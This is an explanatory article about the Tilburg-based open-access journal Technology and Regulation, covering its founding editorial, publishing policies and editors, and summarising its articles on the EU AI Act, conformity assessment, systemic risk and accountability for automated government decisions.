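# Technology and Regulation (TechReg): Tilburg's open-access journal and its work on AI regulation

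## What the journal is, who edits it and how it publishes

*Technology and Regulation* (TechReg) is a peer-reviewed journal on law, technology and society. It is based at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and the university's press publishes it online. The journal charges neither readers nor authors, a model known as diamond open access. Much of it deals with European Union law, but its contributors include philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists as well as lawyers. Between its launch in May 2019 and mid-November 2026, it published 100 items, about a third of them on AI or algorithms. The TechREG Chronicle, whose first edition was Competition Policy International's *Regulating Digital Economy* (2021), is a separate publication with its own editors.

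### From a call for papers to a free journal

The earliest trace of the journal is a short call for papers titled *Technology & Regulation (TechReg)*. The text is undated, but the file name suggests November 2018. By then the journal already had its name, its interdisciplinary aim, a promise to charge nobody, and an editor-in-chief, Ronald Leenes, a Tilburg professor of regulation by technology. Before the launch, the editors changed the wording from "new and emerging" technologies to "existing and emerging" ones, and expanded a question about the dangers of steering people's behaviour through technology to include the benefits.

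Technology and Regulation's first volume, *Vol. 2019* (2019), went online on 20 May 2019. A member of the editorial board announced it the next day on a mailing list for surveillance researchers (Newell (2019), *Journal Launch*). The volume eventually contained four pieces: an editorial by Leenes, invited articles by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and a paper by Markus Naarttijärvi on police use of opaque algorithms.

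In the opening editorial, *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, Leenes (2019) first gave a practical reason for starting the journal. Commercial publishers do useful work, but either readers pay for it through subscriptions or authors pay through fees. Leenes needed the journals of ACM and IEEE, the two big computing and engineering societies, for European research projects, but Tilburg's library did not subscribe to them because the university has no science departments. Researchers with large grants can budget for author fees, but their colleagues without such grants cannot. The Department of Law, Technology, Markets, and Society, which includes TILT, therefore took on the running costs with the help of a university grant. Leenes did not say how long the grant would last, and he asked readers to volunteer as reviewers and board members.

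TILT had been studying law and technology since 1994, but most of Leenes's editorial is about whether that subject exists. Allens Hub's *Hub members involvement in two new journals*, a notice from a research centre in Sydney, names him as TILT's director around the time of the launch.

### The Law of the Horse

Leenes opens with a dentist in The Hague who tampered with his meter to tap electricity. Dutch criminal law punished the taking of "goods", which lawyers understood as things a person can pick up and carry away. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court looked instead at the rule's purpose. It held that the rule was there to protect people's assets, and that electricity is an asset because people can control it, transfer it and put a value on it. In 1982 the court applied the same reasoning to a bank balance, in the case of a woman who had spent money paid to her by mistake.

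Computer data did not fit so easily. In 1995 the court refused to treat a PIN code that a robber had forced someone to reveal like a stolen object, because the victim still knew the code. A year later it took the same line on files that a network manager had copied. But in 2012 it held that a virtual mask and amulet, which a player of the online game RuneScape had been forced to hand over, could be stolen because only one player could have them at a time. Leenes thinks judges must now work out in each new case whether the data behave like physical things or like copies.

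All of this could be ordinary criminal law slowly catching up. The American judge Frank Easterbrook took roughly that view of cyberlaw as a whole at a 1996 conference on the subject in Chicago. He borrowed a joke from a former dean of the law school there, who had said that nobody should teach "the Law of the Horse". Such a course would collect cases on horse sales, horse kicks and racing licences, and its students would miss the general rules of contract and injury that explain them all. Easterbrook thought a course on cyberlaw would fail in the same way.

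Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, answered that cyberspace does teach something general. Hardware and software determine what people can do online, so studying the internet shows the limits of law as a way to steer behaviour. Leenes accepts only part of this. He writes that the point was new to lawyers but not to philosophers of technology, and that it is not a unifying principle like those of contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs). He thinks the British scholar Andrew Murray is probably right that Lessig never rebutted Easterbrook and merely pleaded special circumstances.

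Leenes finds Brownsword's reply more convincing. Easterbrook predicted that cyberlaw had no future, but it now has institutes, journals and degree programmes. That is true, but it only shows that the field survived, since a subject can fill a journal for years without having principles of its own. Leenes seems to know this, because he then describes an "identity crisis" among his colleagues, who keep asking whether technology law exists, where its boundaries lie and who "we" are.

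### What counts as technology regulation

His own outline of the field starts from Julia Black's broad definition of regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" towards some standard or goal. Under that definition, companies can regulate as well as states, for example through the region codes that stop a DVD player from playing discs sold on another continent. Some scholars reserve the word for governments and would not count these codes as regulation.

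Technology is harder to define. A dictionary definition covers every tool that people use to change their surroundings, including paper, and Leenes wonders whether a journal like his should publish on the regulation of paper. He answers that a technology matters to the field for as long as new uses of it cause friction in the law, though he admits that this may be a tautology. He also concedes to the Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses that lawmakers hardly ever regulate a technology as such, and instead regulate a whole arrangement of people and machines. He keeps "technology regulation" as a convenient shorthand.

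Another scholar, Michael Guihot, proposed the name "technology law", arguing that a field meant to stand beside health law or environmental law should also be called law. Leenes rejects the name because he wants the field to study how to regulate as well as what the rules are, which also requires economists, philosophers and sociologists. Doctrinal analysis, which uses statutes, cases and commentary to work out what the law requires, would be one of several methods.

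Leenes mainly asks future authors to be patient and methodical. He complains that scholars, officials and industry groups too often decide that a new technology needs a new law before anyone has established what the problem is and which existing rules already cover it. As one remedy, he describes a two-step test by Arthur Cockfield and Jason Pridmore. The researcher first identifies the interest that the existing law protects and checks whether the technology disturbs it. The researcher moves to the second step only if it does, studying the technology's effects on people more broadly and then looking for solutions less bound to precedent. Leenes also wants a better account of regulatory failure, which makes no sense unless someone states what the rule was supposed to achieve. He notes that the Dutch rules on website cookies look like a failure, yet Dutch politicians had never agreed on their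 purpose.

Leenes also raises a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma, after Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet see why it should be changed. By the time the harm is plain, changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma recurs in nearly every debate about AI law, and the editorial offers no solution.

In *About the Journal*, Technology and Regulation's editors invite work on the internet, AI, robotics, neurotechnology, nanotechnology, biotechnology, energy and climate technology, and health and food technology, among other subjects. They ask authors four questions: how new technologies shape society for good and ill, whether anyone should steer technology towards social goals (and which), what the benefits and dangers of regulating people through technology are, and how best to respond to innovation.

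They define regulation in Lessig's terms, as law, market, norms and architecture. All four can slow a driver down. Law sets a speed limit backed by a fine. The market works through prices, for example when an insurer charges fast drivers more. Norms work when passengers complain and the driver slows down out of embarrassment. Architecture works through physical design, such as a speed bump (Leenes's own example), which makes speeding unpleasant whether or not the driver knows the rule or fears a fine. Software can constrain behaviour in the same way, which is why lawyers speak of "regulation by design".

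This wide scope excludes very little, so the journal's contents lists do not settle the boundaries of the field. The journal has published a study of the data that cities extract from wastewater, in *Vol. 2022* (2022), and one of Jamaica's national identity scheme, in *Vol. 2024* (2024).

### What happens to a manuscript

Authors must remove their names from the text before submitting it through the journal's website. Under the 2025 rules in Technology and Regulation's *Submissions*, papers should be 8,000 to 12,000 words including footnotes, preferably in British English, with an abstract of around 120 words and some ten keywords. References go into footnotes in the OSCOLA style, the Oxford standard for citing legal sources, with no separate bibliography. According to the checklist, authors should consult the editors about anything over 12,000 words, but the guidelines set that threshold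 at 15,000.

An editor reads the paper first and can reject it without review if it falls outside the scope, ignores the guidelines or seems otherwise unsuitable. Papers that pass go to a referee under double-blind review, so the referee and the author don't know each other's identity. Referees advise on originality and merit, and the editors decide. The guidelines refer only to "an independent referee", so it is unclear whether one report can be enough. The editors aim to finish in under three months. Accepted authors then receive a proof in which they can correct small mistakes but not rewrite the paper.

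The journal publishes yearly volumes instead of quarterly issues. Each article goes online once it is typeset and joins that year's volume, which keeps growing until December or later. Special issues are part of the yearly volumes and collect papers on one theme, sometimes from a conference. The editors have also sold the first three volumes in print.

Technology and Regulation uses double-blind review, charges no fees to authors or readers, and leaves copyright with the author, according to its *Policies*. Articles appear under one of two Creative Commons licences. CC BY 4.0 lets anyone reuse and adapt the text if they credit the author, while CC BY-NC-ND rules out commercial use and altered versions. The footer of the journal's *Archives* shows only CC BY 4.0, so anyone who wants to translate or adapt an article would need to check the licence on the article itself.

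Records also differ on smaller points. The journal gives its publisher as Open Press TiU, Tilburg University's press, with technical support from the Dutch platform Openjournals, but an outside directory lists Openjournals as the publisher. The journal's own serial number is 2666-139X, but Open Press Tilburg University's *Technology and Regulation* has another, 2773-1715. The DOIs, the permanent identifiers used in citations, come with two prefixes, and a citation with either can be genuine. The site footer has the older prefix, 10.26116. The web page for Leiser and Harbinja's 2020 article on British platform rules, *CONTENT NOT AVAILABLE* (the capitals are part of the title), has the newer one, 10.71265, but the article's PDF still has the older one.

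Technology and Regulation's *AI Policy* allows authors to use AI tools to edit language, organise a text, explore literature, brainstorm, write code or analyse data. They may not name a tool as an author or rely on AI-generated references without checking them. Authors must disclose any use beyond basic language correction in the cover letter, stating the tool's name, the purpose and the extent of their oversight, and the editors publish that statement with the article. Reviewers may not have an AI tool write their report or put a confidential manuscript into an outside system. An author who deliberately gives false information risks a two-year ban. The policy describes no method for detecting undeclared use, so compliance depends a good deal on authors' honesty.

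### The editors

Leenes has been editor-in-chief from the start. The newest version of the journal's *Editorial Team*, from 25 April 2026, lists eleven editors who handle papers under him and one junior editor. The post of managing director is vacant.

Eleni Kosta, Raphaël Gellert, Nadezhda Purtova and Bart van der Sloot work on privacy and data protection. Inge Graef and Giorgio Monti are competition lawyers. Sofia Ranchordás works on public law, Leonie Reins on energy and environmental law, Eliza Mik on contracts and software meant to execute them, and Esther Keymolen on the philosophy of technology. Lilian Edwards of Newcastle University, a long-established internet law scholar, joined after the launch. Several of them also write for the journal, including Edwards, who contributed an article on automated government in Britain.

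The share of the journal's editors who work at Tilburg fell from seven of eight in May 2019 to six of eleven by April 2026, partly because some moved to other universities and kept their role.

The journal has an advisory board of 18, with members from universities in Europe, North America and Australia, and one from the World Bank. They include Karen Yeung and Mireille Hildebrandt, who both write on law and computing, and Bennett Moses and Murray, whose criticisms of the field Leenes discussed in his editorial. The members are the same 18 listed in Newell's 2019 announcement.

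On 3 December 2025 the journal announced three more board members (*Editorial board extended*, 2025). Michèle Finck is professor of law and artificial intelligence in Tübingen, Heiko Richter holds a chair in private law and the regulation of the digital economy in Speyer, and Giovanni De Gregorio holds a chair in law and technology at Católica in Lisbon. The journal said it was expanding the board because submissions were rising and their topics were following the "Brussels Digital Agenda", meaning the run of EU laws on data, platforms and AI. Five students joined at the same time to help with editorial work. None of the three professors appears on the April 2026 page, which evidently lags behind the announcements.

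### How much of it is about AI

The table uses the journal's yearly contents lists to show how far the journal has turned towards AI. It counts every separately titled piece, including editorials and introductions. A piece counts as being on AI or algorithms if its title or abstract names AI, machine learning, algorithms or automated decision-making (using software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people) as part of its subject, not just in passing.

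| Volume | Items | Of these, in special issues | On AI or algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | 19 | 9 | 12 |
| 2026 (to mid-November) | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 32 |

The rule excludes three related articles, one each on predictive policing, facial recognition and writing data protection law into software, because their abstracts do not use the key words. Including them would bring the total to 35. The list in Technology and Regulation's *Vol. 2025* (2025) also skips pages 137 to 171, so the count for that year could be slightly low.

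AI was a side interest through 2024, with 15 items out of 67, but it accounts for 17 out of 33 in the two volumes since. The timing fits the passage of the EU's AI Act in 2024 and the journal's stated reason for enlarging its board. But special issues distort numbers this small. Seven of the twelve AI items in 2025 came from a single special issue with papers from TILT's July 2024 conference. A special issue on data and decolonisation lowered the AI share in 2024, because it supplied almost half of the volume and only one of its eleven pieces was about AI. In Technology and Regulation's *Vol. 2026* (2026), where the special issue is about security, the AI share is back to roughly a third.

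### Three EU laws behind the articles

Most of the AI articles assume that the reader knows three EU regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Whoever decides why and how to use such data needs a legal ground, such as consent, and must tell people what happens to their data and let them see it. Article 22 restricts decisions that are made by software alone and seriously affect someone, and it lets that person contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets the duties of online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties and must assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as damage to elections or public health. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU amended in 2026,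 sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. The top tier is a few forbidden practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The second tier is high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. They must also complete a conformity assessment before sale or use, in which the provider or an outside body checks that those requirements are met. The third tier requires transparency, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots, have separate rules, and the most capable of them carry extra obligations because they too may cause systemic risk.

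## Articles on the EU AI Act, part by part

Most of the journal's articles on the AI Act describe a text that the EU has since changed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

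A system put on the market before its duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the requirements.

Other parts of the Act already apply, the original bans since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

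### The ban on live facial recognition

The Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. In the 2025 volume of Technology and Regulation, Xavier Tracol compares this rule with US ones. Some US legislators banned or suspended police use of the technology, while others regulated it in more detail. The EU legislature considered banning live use but settled for what Tracol calls a "partial ban" with "many broad exceptions".

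Police may still scan faces live to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. Searching stored footage afterwards is not banned but is classed as high-risk.

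Kasia Söderlund, who writes in the same volume about regulators' access to AI systems, calls these exceptions "narrowly defined". Each is fairly narrow, but together they cover much of what police want the technology for. The best argument for the compromise is the approval rule, which limits when police switch the system on. However, they still need to have the cameras and software in place beforehand.

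The 2026 amendment did not change these exceptions. It added bans on AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and for making child sexual abuse material, both in force since 2 December 2026. These bans also cover general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. But the delay of the Act's safeguards for searches of stored footage to December 2027 strengthens Tracol's point. Until then, police use of such searches depends on data protection and national law.

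### Who checks a high-risk system

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which check applies to which high-risk system. All four authors work at the German Accreditation Body, which accredits certifiers, though they write in their own name. Their work may incline them to favour outside checks, but readers can at least verify their account of the procedures against the laws it cites.

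A system is high-risk if its use is on the Annex III list, with an exception for minor tasks. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product's safety law requires an outside check before sale. Notified bodies carry out these checks. They are mostly private companies that a national authority has approved, and the manufacturer pays them.

For Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system under a procedure called internal control. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying the official technical standards.

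For products, the AI Act uses whatever procedure the product's own law prescribes. Jacobs and colleagues provide a table showing which procedures, or combinations of them, a manufacturer may choose for each product category, from toys and boats to gas appliances. Most of the procedures come from a common EU set of eight modules, A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. Under module B, a notified body examines the design of a product type, and under module G, it examines each item. Under module H, the notified body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and dealing with faults.

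Annex VII sets out the Act's own third-party assessment, which covers both the technical documentation and the quality management system and is followed by audits. The closest match among the EU's common assessment modules is H1, a variant of module H. Among the product laws, Jacobs and colleagues found H1 only in those on lifts and cableways.

### What the borrowed checks miss

Their main complaint is that the product laws classify products by dangers that have little to do with AI. If a product seems harmless enough for its manufacturer to check alone, the AI inside it is not classed as high-risk, even if the AI makes the product dangerous. Even according to the Act's own recitals, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

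The worst gap they found concerns custom-made medical devices. A notified body normally assesses the riskiest devices, but it does not assess a device made for one patient unless the device is an implant of the highest risk class. Custom software could therefore guide a life-or-death treatment decision without counting as high-risk AI. (They cite Rule 22 of the medical devices law for the risk class of such software, but the wording is from Rule 11.) The 2026 amendment did not close the gap, but the gap may be small in practice, since a device is custom-made only if a prescriber orders it for a particular patient, and most medical software serves many patients.

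The amendment supports Jacobs and colleagues on a disputed point about standards. Makers of some toys and boats can skip the outside check by a notified body if they follow official standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in these products can still be high-risk, although the Act, read literally, would exclude it because the check is avoidable. The Act lets these manufacturers skip the check only if they also follow the standards for AI, and that condition would be pointless if their products were never high-risk. The European Union has now kept the condition. It has also added that high-risk status does not oblige a manufacturer to choose an outside check that the product law leaves optional, which only makes sense if such products can be high-risk.

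Jacobs and colleagues praised the Machinery Regulation for requiring an outside check on self-learning safety components. The amendment to the AI Act moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where almost none of the Act applies directly, so protection now depends on machinery law.

Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that the borrowed procedures suit AI. A system that keeps learning, or whose workings nobody can follow, may pass an inspection and get worse later, so the assessor needs to know how the company will notice the decline and respond. Many of the modules involve no audit of the quality system, and the original Act added only an examination of the technical file. The Commission's draft amendment would have added the audit but dropped the technical examination, so under module H an assessor could have approved a company without testing its AI.

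Their article came out on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the final amendment. The final text requires both the audit and the technical examination, followed by surveillance, so it formally resolves most of this objection. But by August 2027 the Commission must also specify which of the Act's duties may be limited where a product law protects people equally well. Those decisions could narrow the check again, although the overall level of protection may not fall.

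### Two systems compared

The table shows how these steps apply to two systems under the amended law. One ranks job applications, and the other, an AI component in a hospital scanner, marks suspected brain bleeds for the radiologist.

| Step | CV-ranking software | Bleed detector in a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the exception for minor tasks does not cover software that profiles people | A failure would endanger patients, and medical-device law requires a notified body |
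| Who checks it | The provider alone | A notified body, as part of the ordinary device assessment |
| What the check covers | Technical file, quality system and plan for monitoring after sale | Technical file and quality system, with extra tests where needed and regular audits |
| What the check may miss | Faults the provider overlooks or plays down, and bias that grows as employers' choices feed back into the data | Lower accuracy for some groups of patients, if assessors look mainly for physical hazards |
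| When the duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The missing audits were never much of a problem for the scanner, because the usual procedure for medical devices already covers the quality system. They mattered more for products like gas appliances, where a manufacturer can choose modules that assess only the product.

The CV software has the weaker check because no outsider has to review it before sale. The EU explains in the Act's recitals that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while these uses pose a different kind of risk. The Commission can later require notified bodies for more Annex III uses. The amendment did not change this arrangement, so the criticism of self-checking still applies.

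### What regulators may see

Scrutiny of the CV software therefore comes mainly after sale and depends on what regulators can see. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, separates two obstacles. An AI system may be too complex for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. Even a simple decision tree is a black box to outsiders if the company won't disclose it. Companies mostly rely on trade secrecy, which protects information that is secret and valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no time limit, but EU trade secrets law allows disclosure to public authorities in the public interest.

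One way to use that opening is "qualified transparency", a term the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale coined for giving trusted experts full access to a system under a duty of confidentiality. Söderlund adds that the experts must understand both the technology and its social setting, be independent and be backed by sanctions. To show why independence matters, she contrasts two investigations of Google's search results. The US Federal Trade Commission closed its case with a short statement, while the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017.

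Söderlund works out from the Act's provisions who gets access to what. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, have the widest powers. They can inspect premises without notice and obtain a high-risk system's technical documents and its training and test data. If that is not enough to judge whether the system complies, they can demand the source code. Notified bodies see much the same documents but not the source code, which the Commission's first draft would have given them. The authorities and notified bodies must all keep what they learn confidential.

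She concludes that the Act establishes qualified transparency, which seems right. She also suggests that the Act may reduce what counts as a trade secret, because information that the standards require companies to disclose would count as generally known. That does not follow, because a file that a regulator must keep confidential is still secret from everyone else. Companies find the arrangement acceptable for this reason.

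Söderlund expects notified bodies to review few of the Annex III systems before sale, leaving national authorities to catch problems afterwards across the whole market. Many of these authorities may lack money and specialists, as happened with the GDPR, and some governments may enforce the Act leniently to attract business. Söderlund also argues that a full technical file does not make a neural network intelligible. The Act requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent", and private standards bodies will largely decide what that means.

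The 2026 amendment eases the second problem for national authorities by moving part of their work to the Commission's AI Office. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It would supervise CV software from a developer of large models, for example, while a national regulator would supervise the same software from a start-up that licenses someone else's model. The Office can enter premises, seal records, order a company to explain its system and impose daily penalties until the company complies. The amendment provides the Office with "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's budget procedure, so Söderlund's doubts about its capacity remain.

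Equality bodies and data protection authorities used to have a direct right to documents about Annex III systems. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get the material from the company if necessary. In return, they can request any information under the Act, not just documents about Annex III systems. For now the delay matters more, because the provider of a hiring tool does not have to write the main file regulators would want until December 2027.

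### Systemic risk in two laws

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must look for large-scale dangers themselves. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, compares this duty with the one the DSA places on very large platforms. (The journal's website lists the article as *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory approach in EU digital legislation*.) The Commission supervises both duties. Platforms must repeat their risk assessment at least once a year and undergo an outside audit.

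A platform qualifies by its number of users, but a model qualifies mainly by its capabilities, so a model with few customers can count. The Act presumes that a model's capabilities are high enough if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Palumbo still sees a single approach, because both laws concern large-scale harm to society and their lists of what needs protection overlap.

"Systemic" could mean that a risk comes from a large technical system, or that it threatens a social system such as public debate. Palumbo accepts both meanings but gives more weight to the second, since otherwise the law would hardly need a separate category. A false post that ruins one person's reputation harms an individual, while a feed that leaves millions unable to tell real election news from fake damages the public debate they all depend on.

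Such damage is hard to measure. EU law took the term from financial regulation, where supervisors can at least trace how one bank's failure spreads to its lenders. There is no agreed account of what "civic discourse" consists of or how it breaks down. Palumbo looks to the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights for guidance on which interests count, but admits that these texts do not explain how digital technology threatens those interests.

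Companies therefore have wide discretion over which risks to reduce and how, including risks to contested values such as public security. The GDPR also makes companies assess risks to people's rights, but those rights are established legal concepts. Palumbo objects to this mixture of public and private government, in which a company makes political choices and the Commission reviews them. In a blog post, *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) says more bluntly that risk-based regulation can go too far.

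The best reply is that legislators cannot list every danger of a fast-changing technology in advance, and that official guidance can narrow companies' discretion. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models does this by singling out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Most of these are easier to test for than damage to civic discourse. But the code is voluntary and the legislature did not write it, so it only partly answers the objection about who should decide.

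The amendment did not change the systemic-risk duties, but Palumbo's question has become more pressing because the Commission can now penalise a developer for doing too little and will have to decide how much is enough. The AI Office is now also in charge of AI built into very large platforms, so Commission officials supervise a social network's image generator under both laws. This fits the view that the EU is running one regime.

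### Who has the power and who has the knowledge

Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, asks who will shape the Act in practice rather than examining individual duties. She uses the idea of a "regulatory space", which goes back to a 1989 essay by Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran. On this view, public bodies and private organisations already share a field of regulation before a new law arrives. Some have legal powers, while others have what Kutscher calls extra-legal capacities, such as expertise or money. Her abstract describes the Act as "almost there", although it had been in force for ten months when the article appeared in June 2025.

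The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are a good test of this approach. They cannot fine anyone or pass a law, but if a company follows their official AI standards, its system is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The standards were late, and the European Union gave that as a reason for changing the Act. A study of legal powers alone would have missed the effect of this delay.

The AI Office is the reverse case. In 2026 it gained sweeping legal powers and permission to appoint outside experts and auditors, which suggests that the legislators did not expect it to have all the expertise it needs. The weakness of Kutscher's approach is that a map of resources shows only who could influence an outcome. Finding out who did would take interviews, drafts or lobbying records.

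### Style, and whose security

Kutscher also cites a 2022 article in the journal in which Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert criticise the style of EU technology laws. They name three habits: "act-ification", the fashion for calling regulations "Acts"; "GDPR mimesis", the copying of the GDPR's design; and "EU law brutality", the force with which EU rules override national legal traditions.

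They wrote when the AI Act was still a proposal, and their charge that it copies the GDPR is only partly true of the final law. The map by Jacobs and colleagues shows that the Act's rules for high-risk systems come largely from product-safety law. The AI Office's new powers to accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties closely resemble those in the DSA. Copying can also be defended, since companies and regulators already know how the borrowed parts work. The charge of brutality looks stronger since the 2026 amendment, which took a group of AI systems away from national authorities.

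Barrie Sander, writing in Technology and Regulation (2026), asks whose security the EU has in mind. Sander reads the AI Act, the DSA and the EU's law on critical raw materials as stories in which the EU casts itself as a hero with green, democratic and rights-based ambitions. Sander calls the result "tragic governance" because the hero has a fatal flaw, a restricted view of who needs protecting. This view leaves communities near mines, digital activists and "people on the move" (migrants and refugees) exposed.

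The AI Act treats many uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control as high-risk. Sander partly accepts this kind of reply to critics, and finds "footholds" in each law that they can use to contest the dominant idea of security. But providers and authorities register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so migrants and their lawyers depend on regulators to check the entries for them. The amendment also weakens the high-risk rules as a foothold for now, because the duties for border systems don't start until December 2027 and many older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

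## Articles on holding automated decisions to account

The AI Act leaves most of the checking to companies and regulators. People whose benefits, visas or prison places depend on software also need ways to find out what it did and to object. Lawyers use the term algorithmic accountability for arrangements that require those who use an algorithm to explain it, justify it and answer for its effects. Seven articles in the journal deal with such arrangements, mostly in government. Some focus on checks made before anyone uses a system, others on checks made while staff are working with it or after it has affected someone.

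### What Parliament and the courts miss

A British government department can change how it treats thousands of people by buying software, whereas ministers need Parliament to change a statute. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) draws on statutes, judgments, earlier research and a register of government systems kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The register listed at least 55 systems that the government had used, and the developers of 29 were undisclosed or unknown.

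Scrutiny first fails when a system is designed or bought. Programmers translate legal rules into code, often with nobody involved who knows the relevant law. One tool picks out immigration cases for officers to act on, filtering people by nationality, age and a third protected characteristic that officials blacked out in the documents they released. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards write that there is "no way to scrutinise" how systems with unknown developers were designed. This claim is too strong, because a freedom of information request revealed at least part of how the immigration tool works.

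Parliament then has no say before the system goes live. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards regard code as a form of law, so they see Parliament's absence as a missing step in lawmaking. The comparison is a little too broad, because it would also cover the manuals and internal guidance that departments have always used without a vote in Parliament, though a claimant's lawyer can at least read a manual.

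That leaves the courts, which may defer to the government without examining the software. During the pandemic, judges ruled on measures that relied on software without examining how it worked. English law also presumes that a computer works properly unless someone shows otherwise. The Post Office scandal showed the danger of this, as courts convicted innocent branch managers on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Yet the High Court exposed Horizon's defects in 2019, and a year later the Court of Appeal examined the technical evidence on police facial recognition. Judges can evidently assess software when given the evidence, so Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards describe deference only as a risk.

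They also object to rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, because adding a token human can exempt a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, passed three months after their article came out, partly addresses this by counting a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. But the Act also allows such decisions in more situations, subject to safeguards, which makes checks before use more important.

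### Assessments before use, audits in court

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want the law to require an impact assessment before the government deploys or buys an automated system. Assessors would test the system against data protection, equality and human rights law, and the government could not use it if it failed. At present, the person harmed has to discover the error and persuade officials to correct it. The proposal would require the government and its suppliers to show in advance that the system was lawful.

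There are several models to choose from. Canada uses a questionnaire, the Netherlands maps risks to human rights, and the Council of Europe adds consultation, a plan for reducing harm and repeated reviews. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards leave open whether a new AI commission, a parliamentary committee or a forum of existing regulators should be in charge.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards admit that assessments can become box-ticking, and one of their own examples supports this concern. Data protection law already requires consultation with the regulator before some high-risk uses of data, and the government has acknowledged that compliance is low. Compliance with a new duty would probably be no better unless an outside body could stop a launch. They add that a thorough assessment could help the government show that it was not responsible for a later harm. This gives officials a reason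 to do the work well, but it could also protect them from people with a genuine complaint.

The other remedy Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose applies once someone has gone to court. In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and that body has a duty of candour, which requires it to be open with the court about the relevant facts. They propose that algorithmic audits supply those facts and that technical experts explain them to the judge. These audits examine a system's code and data, and also how people use it in practice.

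The duty is demanding, but it helps only people who know that software affected them and can bring a case. The government may also resist disclosure to protect national security or a criminal investigation, or to stop people gaming the system. Even a successful claim may settle only one dispute and leave the wider problem unresolved.

### A Dutch framework, seen from inside

After scandals over discriminatory fraud detection, including one in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, Dutch members of parliament kept asking the interior ministry how it would prevent a repeat. The ministry responded with the Algoritmekader ("algorithm framework"), guidance that collects legal requirements and practical measures for public bodies.

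Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, studied how officials developed the framework's part on discrimination. Between February and September 2024 he analysed documents, joined the working group on bias as a contributing member and attended meetings of a technical team that was building software for the framework. He also interviewed seven people from the ministry, five in the directorate in charge and two on the technical team. The technical team reviewed his notes before he could use them as data. The journal lists Haitsma as an AI governance consultant at the same ministry, which may have helped him gain access. He still criticised the officials he studied, but his account of the outsiders they left out comes only from those officials.

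Haitsma judged the ministry by three principles that the risk researchers Marjolein van Asselt and Ortwin Renn recommend for complex and disputed risks. Under these principles, policymakers should involve the people concerned, use what they contribute, and keep reflecting on the content and the process. He coded the interviews according to the three principles.

The working group included legal, technical and ethical experts from government and universities, but no representatives of citizens. It also left out non-profits. One of its chairs said this was deliberate, so that officials would dare to discuss difficult experiences. The chairs hoped that outsiders would comment on the drafts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents, but only a handful of people responded to each release, most of them from government.

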